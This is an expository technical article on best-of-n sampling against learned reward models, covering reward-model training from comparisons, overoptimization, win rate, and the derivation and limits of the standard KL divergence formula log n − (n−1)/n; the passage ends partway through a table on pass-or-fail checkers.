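# Best-of-n sampling as an optimization budget against a learned reward model

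## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and the idea of an optimization budget

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without training it further. The language model writes n independent responses to a prompt, a second model called the reward model gives each one a numerical score, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Some papers call this rejection sampling or reranking. Researchers call the model that writes the responses the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

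A reward model is a learned approximation of human judgment, and it makes mistakes. The number n controls how strongly selection favors responses that the reward model scores highly. This makes best-of-n a convenient way to study the effects of optimizing an imperfect measure of quality. A little selection usually improves the responses, but enough of it can make them worse.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

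People find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal response themselves, so most reward models learn from comparisons. An early example comes from OpenAI, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and pick the better summary. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y, and trained it to minimize the average of

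$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means a labeler is equally likely to pick either summary, and a gap of 1 means the labeler picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The loss is large when the model gives the rejected summary the higher score, so training pushes the scores toward the order the labelers chose.

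Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The score predicts which response a labeler would pick, which is an imperfect measure of quality. The labels are noisy: on a sample of comparisons, the researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward model also has limited capacity and learns from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues looked for the resulting errors and found a bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred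 the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The team added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the worse version higher about two times in three, presumably because its training data included many posts from other forums where that question belonged. The larger model made the same mistake about a quarter of the time. Because of errors like these, researchers call the learned score a proxy reward.

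### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a language model summarizes one Reddit post four times. The figures below are made up, and in practice nobody sees the true quality column.

| Draw | Proxy reward | True quality | What best-of-n returns if n stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | draw 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | draw 2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | draw 2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | draw 4 |

With n = 4, the language model writes the four summaries independently from the same prompt. The reward model scores each one, and the system returns the fourth summary, which has the highest score, 1.1. The scores imply that a labeler would prefer the fourth summary to the second with probability σ(0.3), or about 57%. In this example that prediction is wrong, perhaps because the fourth summary ends with a tacked-on question that the reward model overrates.

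Only the ranking of the scores matters here. Doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, leads to the same choice. (This is a real convenience, since the scale of a reward model is partly arbitrary.)

The procedure also changes no weights. The same language model responds to each new prompt, and nothing carries over from the last selection. The system needs more compute at the time of use because it has to generate and score n responses to return one. Users still receive a different distribution of responses from the one the language model alone would give them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats best-of-n as a new policy, written π⁽ⁿ⁾, which makes it possible to compare it with a model whose weights have changed.

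### Why n works as a budget

When n = 1, there is only one response, so the reward model has no influence on what the user sees and π⁽¹⁾ is the reference policy. Drawing more responses can't lower the top score, so the average proxy reward rises or stays level as n grows.

Selection tightens quickly as n grows. A single response drawn from the reference policy has a 1% chance of being among the policy's highest-scoring 1%. The best of 16 draws is in that group about 15% of the time, the best of 64 about 47%, and the best of 1,000 practically always.

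The same arithmetic applies to the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one response in a thousand is worthless but exploits a flaw that earns it the top score. With n = 4, the system returns such a response on about 0.4% of prompts, which a developer might never notice. That rises to about 6% with n = 64 and about 63% with n = 1,000. Liu and colleagues also warn that a larger n can worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model, because the flaws become easier to find. High accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses is weak reassurance when n is large, because the responses returned are unusual.

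So n behaves like a budget. The developer decides how much optimization to apply, and a larger n reliably raises proxy reward, though not necessarily quality. But n is an awkward unit of optimization, because going from one draw to two changes the responses a good deal, whereas going from 1,000 to 1,001 changes almost nothing.

### Gold reward, overoptimization, win rate and KL divergence

To find out whether a higher proxy reward reflects better responses, an experimenter needs a separate measure to stand in for true quality, called the gold reward. Human judgments could serve this purpose, but collecting enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, most of them far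 smaller, on 90% of those labels. They could then score every response with both a proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup captures the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

Overoptimization is what happens when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. For best-of-n, it sets in between n and some larger m if

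$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(m)}}[r_{\text{proxy}}] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}[r_{\text{proxy}}] \quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(m)}}[r_{\text{gold}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}[r_{\text{gold}}].$$

These are averages over many prompts and many sets of draws, so the bad fourth draw in the table above is a single accident, of a kind that becomes typical with overoptimization. Gao and colleagues present overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

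The win rate compares an optimized policy π with the reference policy directly. Draw a response y from π and a response z from the reference policy, and ask how often y scores higher, counting a tie as half a win:

$$W = P[r(y) > r(z)] + \tfrac{1}{2}P[r(y) = r(z)].$$

Two identical policies have a win rate of 0.5 against each other. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove that W can never exceed n/(n+1). If ties never happen, each of the n+1 responses (n from best-of-n and one from the reference policy) is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

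The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial policy, we draw responses from the optimized policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the initial one, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. Because the logarithms are natural, the result is in nats. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

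Beirami and colleagues give an example in which a model has only two possible responses, one bad and one good, and produces each half the time. The reward model scores the good one higher. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 2, it therefore returns the good response 75% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats.

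| n | Chance of the good response | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The win rate levels off at 0.75 because even a policy that always returns the good response ties with the reference policy half the time. The KL divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69, because the good response's probability can at most double.

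KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, and its formula does not include the reward. If the reward model had scored the bad response higher, the last column would be the same, but users would get the bad response almost every time. We need the gold reward to determine whether the change in policy was an improvement.

### Origins and present use

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly to test scoring methods, by optimizing hard against each one and then asking people whether they liked the result. Best-of-n allows this without a training run. They sampled from a summarization model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected with n as high as 2,048, using either their reward models or ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts overlapping words between a summary and a human-written one. Selection by ROUGE reached its best result at a smaller n, and that result was well below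 what selection by the reward models achieved.

A year later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Their best system used best-of-n sampling, drawing 64 answers and returning the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time.

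That 68% is well below the win rate the formula gives when the reward model is the judge. If identical scores were rare, the best of 64 answers would then beat a fresh answer about 64 times in 65, or 98% of the time. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the reward model was bad, because an answer can win by a small difference in score, and people comparing two nearly equal answers will split nearly evenly. Some of the gap may still come from error in the reward model, but the two percentages alone can't show how much.

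Liu and colleagues (2026) describe best-of-n as a reranking step that developers can add to almost any model, including one that has already had preference training. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on training a web-browsing agent, uses a similar method to build fine-tuning data. It keeps the best of several attempts according to preset criteria such as correctness, without a learned reward model.

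### Why KL divergence became the common scale

Instead of using best-of-n sampling, developers can use reinforcement learning to change the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses on its own. The value of n can't be compared directly with the number of training steps, but both methods produce a policy, so they can be compared by each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

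Reinforcement learning had brought the quantity with it. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward during training,

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

and the average of the logarithm in that penalty is the KL divergence. The penalty kept the model's output varied. It also kept the model from drifting toward text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training, where its scores deserve less trust. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the purpose of such constraints in the same way: they hold the policy in the region where the learned objective is accurate enough. Beirami and colleagues give a further reason to want a small KL divergence, which is that it suggests the model has kept the abilities it had before. They note that papers now customarily compare methods by plotting expected reward or win rate against KL divergence.

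Two empirical findings encouraged the practice of measuring optimization by KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Gao and colleagues then found simple curves for the gold reward as a function of the same quantity. They described KL divergence "as a resource to be spent", which naturally suggests the term "KL budget" for the amount a method may use. Best-of-n was easy to place on this scale because Stiennon and colleagues had given, in a footnote, a short formula that converts n into a KL divergence.

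*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes a new training algorithm, still plots reward model score against KL divergence from the starting model. Not all training methods use a KL penalty, however. *DAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such a model can move a long way from where it started, making the restriction unnecessary. Separately, to avoid exploiting flaws in a learned reward model, it takes its reward from a rule that checks the final answer.

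Gao and colleagues use KL divergence in their own curves, but they concluded that it should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and add KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter the model's behavior substantially while adding very little KL divergence. They found that KL divergence works well for tracking a single method as it optimizes harder.

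## The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n

The formula that Stiennon and colleagues gave in their footnote is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula depends only on n, the number of responses the system draws, so anyone who knows n can calculate the KL divergence without running either model. The short derivation replaces each response with its rank among all the responses that the reference policy could generate for the same prompt.

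### Replacing responses with ranks

For a given prompt, let the rank u of a response y be the probability that a fresh sample from the reference policy scores no higher than y. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. We assume for now that no two responses get the same score and that each individual response has negligible probability. The ranks of the reference policy's responses are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them are above 0.9 and a hundredth are above 0.99.

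Best-of-n draws n of these ranks independently and keeps the highest. The highest rank falls below a given level t only if all n ranks do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the rank that best-of-n returns:

$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

The reference policy's density is 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the ratio of the best-of-n density to the reference density. With n = 4, best-of-n returns responses at the median half as often as the reference policy does, those at u = 0.9 about 2.9 times as often, and those at the very top four times as often.

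Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the same result in terms of the responses themselves:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x) = n\,u(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

A response y has n chances to appear among the draws, and it wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. This has probability uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the probability that a single draw scores lower than y. The ratio of the best-of-n policy to the base policy at y is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, which depends on y only through its rank u. This makes the problem easy, because it reduces a KL divergence between distributions over long texts to one between distributions over a single number.

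### The integral

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, taken over the responses that best-of-n returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u].$$

The remaining expectation is the average log rank of the winning response. Integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \,du = \Big[u^n \log u\Big]_0^1 - \int_0^1 u^{n-1}\,du = -\frac{1}{n},$$

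since the bracket is zero at both ends. Substituting −1/n into the line above produces the standard formula. For n = 2 it gives 0.693 − 0.5, or 0.193 nats.

Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explain the first term in a 2022 OpenAI post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, so a natural first guess for its KL divergence is log n. A system could take exactly the top 1/n by redrawing until a response falls in that range, which needs n draws on average. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat, and their result for its KL divergence is exactly log n in this case.

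Best-of-n is less strict than sampling only from the top 1/n. With n = 64, the best of the 64 draws falls outside the top 1/64 a little over a third of the time. This lowers the KL divergence from log 64, or 4.16 nats, to 3.17 nats. The second term of the formula, (n−1)/n, is this reduction, and it approaches one nat as n grows.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the reward model never gives two different responses the same score and that no response is likely enough to appear twice among the n draws. Gui and colleagues state these conditions as a one-to-one reward and a continuous distribution of responses. A language model can't strictly satisfy the second condition because its responses are discrete strings. Gui and colleagues consider the assumption mild in practice, since there are so many possible responses and each has a tiny probability.

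Ties matter because best-of-n can't select between responses with equal scores. If the reward model gave every response the same score and ties were broken at random, best-of-n would be identical to the reference policy, and its KL divergence would be zero for any n. The previous section's model, which has only two possible responses, violates the other assumption. Its KL divergence at n = 2 is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19.

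Beirami and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. The n is squared because any two draws might be the same response. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 draws and 499,500 among 1,000, so the formula may be accurate at n = 64 but not at n = 1,000 on the same prompt.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends on neither the reward model nor the prompt. The reward model only orders the responses, and their ranks are uniformly distributed whatever the order. Gui and colleagues note that the KL divergence is therefore the same for every prompt, so averaging it over any set of prompts gives the same value.

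An appendix table in Stiennon and colleagues' paper lists best-of-128 with two reward models, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.7 billion, and the KL divergence is 3.9 nats for both. Reward models of these two sizes agreed on only about 79% of pairs of summaries in the team's tests, so they would often have picked different winners from the same 128 drafts. A more extreme case is a reward model that assigns every possible response a fixed random number. Best-of-64 against that model also has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, but on average the responses get no better.

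The formula also doesn't include response length, so if its assumptions hold, the KL divergence of best-of-n is the same for one-paragraph and ten-page responses. By contrast, when training shifts a model's probabilities a little at every word, the changes can add up over a long response.

A formula like this appeals to experimenters because it gives the KL divergence without any estimation. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, they have to estimate the KL divergence from a finite sample of the model's responses. Gui and colleagues warn that this may be very hard, and that errors are especially harmful when training also optimizes against the estimate, because the optimizer may exploit them. In their experiments, response length varied greatly between models, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this.

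The formula measures distance from the distribution that produced the draws, which isn't always the one a reader assumes. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a language model favor its most likely words more than it otherwise would. The 3.9 nats for best-of-128 is therefore a distance from the model at that temperature. A comparison with a trained model is fair only if both distances are measured from the same distribution.

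### From n to nats

The table gives the KL divergence computed with the standard formula next to the ideal win rate n/(n+1), which is also the average rank of the winning response.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Ideal win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

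Increasing n from 64 to 60,000 more than triples the KL divergence but adds only 1.5 percentage points to the win rate against the reference policy. Once n is past a few dozen, the win rate is therefore nearly useless for measuring how hard the system is optimizing.

Doubling the number of draws raises the KL divergence by

$$\log 2 - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

Doubling n from 1 to 2 adds 0.19 nats to the KL divergence, and doubling it again adds 0.44. Going from 64 to 128 adds 0.685 nats, and each later doubling adds nearly log 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit). At n = 1,000, a single extra draw adds about a thousandth of a nat.

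For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so reaching a KL divergence of D nats takes about e^(D+1) draws per prompt. That is about 400 draws for 5 nats, 60,000 for 10 nats and nearly 9 million for 15 nats. Hilton and Gao used the 60,000 figure to explain why best-of-n is only suitable for a small amount of optimization. In settings such as summarization, they had typically been able to reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. The final summarization models that Stiennon and colleagues trained went further, to 14 and 18 nats. Matching 14 nats with best-of-n would take over 3 million summaries per post.

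### The KL divergence in the opposite direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives a very different answer. The opposite direction averages over the responses that the reference policy writes, and it puts the reference policy's probability on top of the ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}) = -\int_0^1 \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = n - 1 - \log n.$$

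The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1 when u is uniform. At n = 2 the result is 0.31 nats, not much more than the 0.19 in the usual direction. But at n = 64 it is 58.8 compared with 3.17, and at n = 1,000 it is about 992 compared with 5.91.

The gap arises because the two directions average over different responses. The usual direction averages over the responses that best-of-n returns. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the average log ratio can't exceed log n. The opposite direction averages over everything the reference policy writes, including the worse half, which best-of-n almost never returns. With n = 64, best-of-n returns a response of median rank about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as often as the reference policy does. The log ratio for that response is 39.5 nats in this direction, and each additional draw roughly halves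 how often best-of-n returns it. Averaged over all ranks, each extra draw adds nearly one nat, so the divergence grows roughly in proportion to n.

KL divergence in the usual direction is small when the optimized policy mostly returns outputs the reference policy was reasonably likely to write. In the opposite direction, it is small when the optimized policy still writes nearly everything the reference policy used to write. Best-of-n keeps the first divergence fairly small but makes the second very large, because it discards most of the reference policy's range of outputs.

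The names for the two directions cause some confusion. The appendix of *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) uses "reverse" for the usual direction here, with the optimized policy first. For GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries, it reports 0.55 nats in that direction, estimated from sampled texts 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For best-of-64, it reports 3.17 nats, calculated from the standard formula. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the best-of-64 drafts came from FeedME, a fine-tuned relative of GPT-3. The formula therefore gives the distance from FeedME, while 0.55 is a distance from GPT-3 itself.

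### Where the formula came from

Stiennon et al. (2020) give the formula in a footnote in Appendix G.3, without a derivation or conditions. They used it to show that models trained by reinforcement learning were further from the starting model than best-of-n was at the same average reward. Elsewhere in the appendix, they applied it to ten best-of-n policies, with n between 8 and 512 and KL divergences between 1.2 and 5.2 nats. Some summaries from these policies went to the human labelers and became training data for later reward models.

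Hilton and Gao's April 2022 post added the comparison with the top 1/n of the distribution and the condition that the distribution has no "point masses", meaning that no single response has a probability above zero. Later that year, Gao and colleagues cited the 2020 appendix and used the formula to place every best-of-n result on the KL scale in their study of overoptimization. Their largest experiment drew up to 60,000 responses, and they calculated its KL divergence of about 10 nats from the formula instead of measuring it. If the formula is inaccurate, their best-of-n curves are stretched or squeezed along the horizontal axis, but the gold rewards are unaffected.

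Gui and colleagues proved the formula as a theorem in 2024, under their continuity assumption, and credited it to the 2022 account. By then, papers commonly used it to report results. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that use it as the exact KL divergence, including all the earlier ones described here. They prove that it is only an upper bound for a real language model, because the model's responses are discrete.

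## When the standard formula overstates the KL divergence

The standard formula treats every rank between 0 and 1 as a different response. But when a language model gives one response a probability of 5%, that response covers a twentieth of the ranks. Beirami and colleagues derived the exact distribution of best-of-n for this case, and their proof of the upper bound starts from it. The formula's overestimate is negligible for long, varied responses, but it can be very large for short factual answers or when the reward only separates passing responses from failing ones.

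### The exact probability of each response

We assume for now that the reference policy can write only finitely many responses to a prompt and that no two have the same score. We can then lay the responses end to end on a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, giving each one a length equal to its probability. Drawing a response is the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random and taking the response there. Best-of-n picks n points this way and returns the response at the rightmost one.

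Let F⁻(y) and F(y) be the left and right ends of the segment that belongs to a response y. If z is a fresh draw from the reference policy, these are

$$F^-(y|x) = P[r(x,z) < r(x,y)], \qquad F(y|x) = P[r(x,z) \le r(x,y)].$$

All n points land left of F(y) with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them land left of F⁻(y) with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the rightmost point lands inside y's segment, which is the probability that best-of-n returns y:

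$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x) = F(y|x)^n - F^-(y|x)^n.$$

One example in the paper has three possible responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. With n = 2, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19. The middle response gains probability because it beats the worst one and the best one is still rare. With n = 16, the best response has probability 0.81 and the middle one has fallen to 0.19.

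When y's segment is very short, the difference of powers is close to the segment's length times nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is y's rank. The standard formula follows from the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the two descriptions agree when every response is unlikely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) quotes the exact probability and proves the density version under its own technical assumptions.

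### Why the formula can only be too high

When the rightmost point falls in y's segment, it is more likely to be near the segment's right end than its left. The standard formula includes this lean in the KL divergence, but every point in the segment stands for the same text, so the lean doesn't change what the user sees.

We can write the error out for one response. Suppose its segment runs from a to b. Its contribution to the true KL divergence and its contribution to the formula are

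$$(b^n - a^n)\log\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_a^b n v^{n-1}\log\!\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv.$$

Beirami and colleagues show that the integral over a response's segment exceeds that response's actual contribution to the KL divergence by exactly (bⁿ − aⁿ) times another KL divergence. This second divergence is between the distribution of the winning point's position within the segment and the uniform distribution. It can't be negative, so the integral is never smaller than the actual contribution. The integrals over all the segments add up to the integral from 0 to 1, which is the standard formula.

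In the earlier model with one bad and one good response, each equally likely, the formula overstates the KL divergence by 0.062 nats at n = 2. The bad response accounts for 0.048 nats of this and the good one for 0.014.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the same bound with fewer assumptions. He uses the data processing inequality, by which applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the KL divergence between their distributions. He writes the reward of one draw as an increasing function of an exponentially distributed random variable, so the best of n rewards is the same function of the largest of n such variables. The KL divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single exponential is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Turning exponentials into rewards, and rewards back into responses, can't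 increase it.

This proof doesn't need a finite list of responses, so it also covers continuous outputs such as the images a diffusion model generates. It allows different responses to share a score if selection preserves their relative probabilities, as random tie-breaking does. The formula is exact if the reward is one-to-one and its cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. Mroueh derives upper bounds for other measures of distance in the same way, including n − 1 − log n for the KL divergence in the opposite direction. That bound therefore also holds when responses are discrete.

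### How large the error is

With the fair coin at n = 10, best-of-n returns the bad response with probability 1/1,024. The true KL divergence is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.403. The gap widens as n increases, because the true value cannot exceed log 2 while the formula's value keeps growing.

The table compares the formula with exact values for three models. The first is the fair coin, and the second has 1,000 equally likely responses. The third has five responses, of which the highest-scoring has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. Beirami and colleagues plotted all three cases, and the exact values here come from applying their distribution directly.

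| n | Standard formula | Fair coin | 1,000 equally likely responses | Five responses, the best one rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 3.17 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 5.87 | 1.82 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 9.17 |

With 1,000 equally likely responses, the formula is accurate until n reaches about 1,000, and then the true value levels off at log 1,000. In the model with five responses, the KL divergence stays near log 4 while best-of-n almost always returns the second-best response, then climbs steeply once n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the rare best response. An estimate of the amount of optimization based on the formula would miss both the plateau and the steep rise.

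Two results bound the gap between the formula and the truth. If no response has a probability above δ, then

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; 2n(n-1)\,\delta.$$

This is the source of the rule of thumb that n²δ should be far below 1. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the gap is at most 0.008 nats at n = 64, but the bound rises to 2 nats at n = 1,000. A sharper version replaces δ with the sum of the squared probabilities of all responses, which is the chance that two independent draws are identical. The bound is then four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws.

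The bound is often much larger than the actual gap. For 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 64, the bound is 8 nats, which is more than the formula's own value, and the actual gap is about 0.0002 nats. In their conclusion, Beirami and colleagues give a looser and more useful condition, which they describe as rough: the formula is accurate when n times the probability of the returned response is far below 1.

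The other result bounds the gap from below. Let ε be the reference policy's probability of writing the highest-scoring response. As n grows, best-of-n returns that response nearly every time, and the KL divergence approaches log(1/ε). The formula keeps growing like log n, so when nε is large the gap is about log(nε) − 1 nats. With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true value can't exceed log 100, or 4.61.

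### An estimator that uses the probability of the returned response

Applying the exact distribution requires the rank of every response, which nobody has for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only one probability, ε. With s = (1−ε)ⁿ, it can be written as

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = s\left[\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\log s)\right] + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}.$$

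If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response, then s is the chance that none of the n draws is that response. The square bracket is the average log ratio in that case, calculated as if the lower-scoring responses formed a continuous range. The factor 1 − s is the chance that the system returns the top response, and the final logarithm is the exact log ratio for that response. So d_n(ε) treats the top response exactly and applies the reasoning behind the standard formula to the rest.

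The expression becomes the standard formula as ε approaches 0, and it is correctly zero at ε = 1, when the model has only one possible response. For the fair coin at n = 10, where ε = 0.5, it gives 0.687 nats, and the true value is 0.685.

If ε is the probability of the top response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. In practice, a developer doesn't know which of all possible responses would score highest, so the estimator uses the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n returned. That probability is the product of the probabilities the policy assigned to each token of the response, under the same sampling settings that produced the draws. The developer repeats the procedure with fresh sets of n draws and averages the results.

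With this substitution, the average is only conjectured to be an upper bound on the true KL divergence. The researchers have no proof, but they found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments. They did prove that the estimate always lies between zero and the standard formula. A simpler expression, the logarithm of (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε, where ε is again the probability of the returned response, has an average that is a proven upper bound. However, this bound is too high by about one nat when responses are very unlikely, which is where the standard formula works well. Since the standard formula is also an upper bound, the smaller of the two is as well.

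The estimate can vary a lot between runs. For the five-response model in the table at n = 1,000, the system returns the second-best response about nine times in ten, and the estimate is 1.39 nats. Otherwise it returns the rare best response, and the estimate is 5.91 nats. The average is 1.82, which matches the true value, but a developer who ran the procedure twice would probably get 1.39 both times. Averaging over M runs divides the standard deviation by √M, and each run requires sampling n responses.

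### Tests on uniform distributions and on Gemma

Beirami and colleagues compared the estimator with exact values on models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely responses. The estimator stayed close to the exact values, even where n was much larger than the number of responses and the formula was far off. It also followed the steps in the five-response case. In another case, with 200 responses, the best, second-best and third-best had probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The KL divergence began to level off twice, and rose again each time n became large enough to find the next better response, at around 1,000 and then 100,000 draws.

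They then tested a real language model, the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, at a temperature of 1 on four prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. One prompt asks for three tips for staying healthy, and another asks for the function of a computer motherboard. Two of the four leave the model little freedom, most clearly "What is the capital of France?". On those two, the standard formula overstated the KL divergence even at n of about 20, and the estimator was considerably more accurate.

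It is easy to see why. If a model gives one particular sentence about Paris with a probability of 0.9, and that sentence also scores highest, the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, however many answers the system draws. The formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20. (The 0.9 is an illustration; the paper shows its results for these prompts only as curves.)

The researchers call these four prompts cherry-picked, and their choice of reward probably also enlarged the effect. The reward was the response's log-likelihood under the model, so the highest-scoring response was also the most likely one, which makes ε as large as it can be for a given prompt. A second run that rewarded short responses showed similar trends, but short responses also tend to be likely. A learned reward model often gives longer text higher scores, as the one for summaries did, and the formula should be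 more accurate in those cases. The experiment therefore shows that the error occurs on a real model with ordinary prompts, but not how large it usually is.

### When the reward is only pass or fail

Many systems choose among responses with a pass-or-fail checker, such as one that runs a program's tests or compares a final answer to the key. Many responses then get the same score, so the assumption that no two scores are equal fails badly. The KL divergence in this case has a short exact expression, derived below from the definitions rather than taken from a published theorem about best-of-n.

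Suppose a draw from the reference policy passes with probability p. The system returns a random passing response if there is one, and otherwise a random failing one. It returns a passing response unless all n draws fail, so the chance of a pass is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The checker can't tell passing responses apart, so selection leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Every passing response becomes q/p times as likely as before, and every failing response (1−q)/(1−p) times as likely. The average log ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns is therefore

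$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.2 and n = 16, q is 0.972 and the KL divergence is 1.44 nats, while the standard formula gives 1.84. The KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), which here is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

| Pass rate of one draw | Pass rate of best-of-16 | KL divergence (nats) | Standard formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
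| 50% | 99.998% | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 20% | 97.2% | 1.44 | 1.84 |
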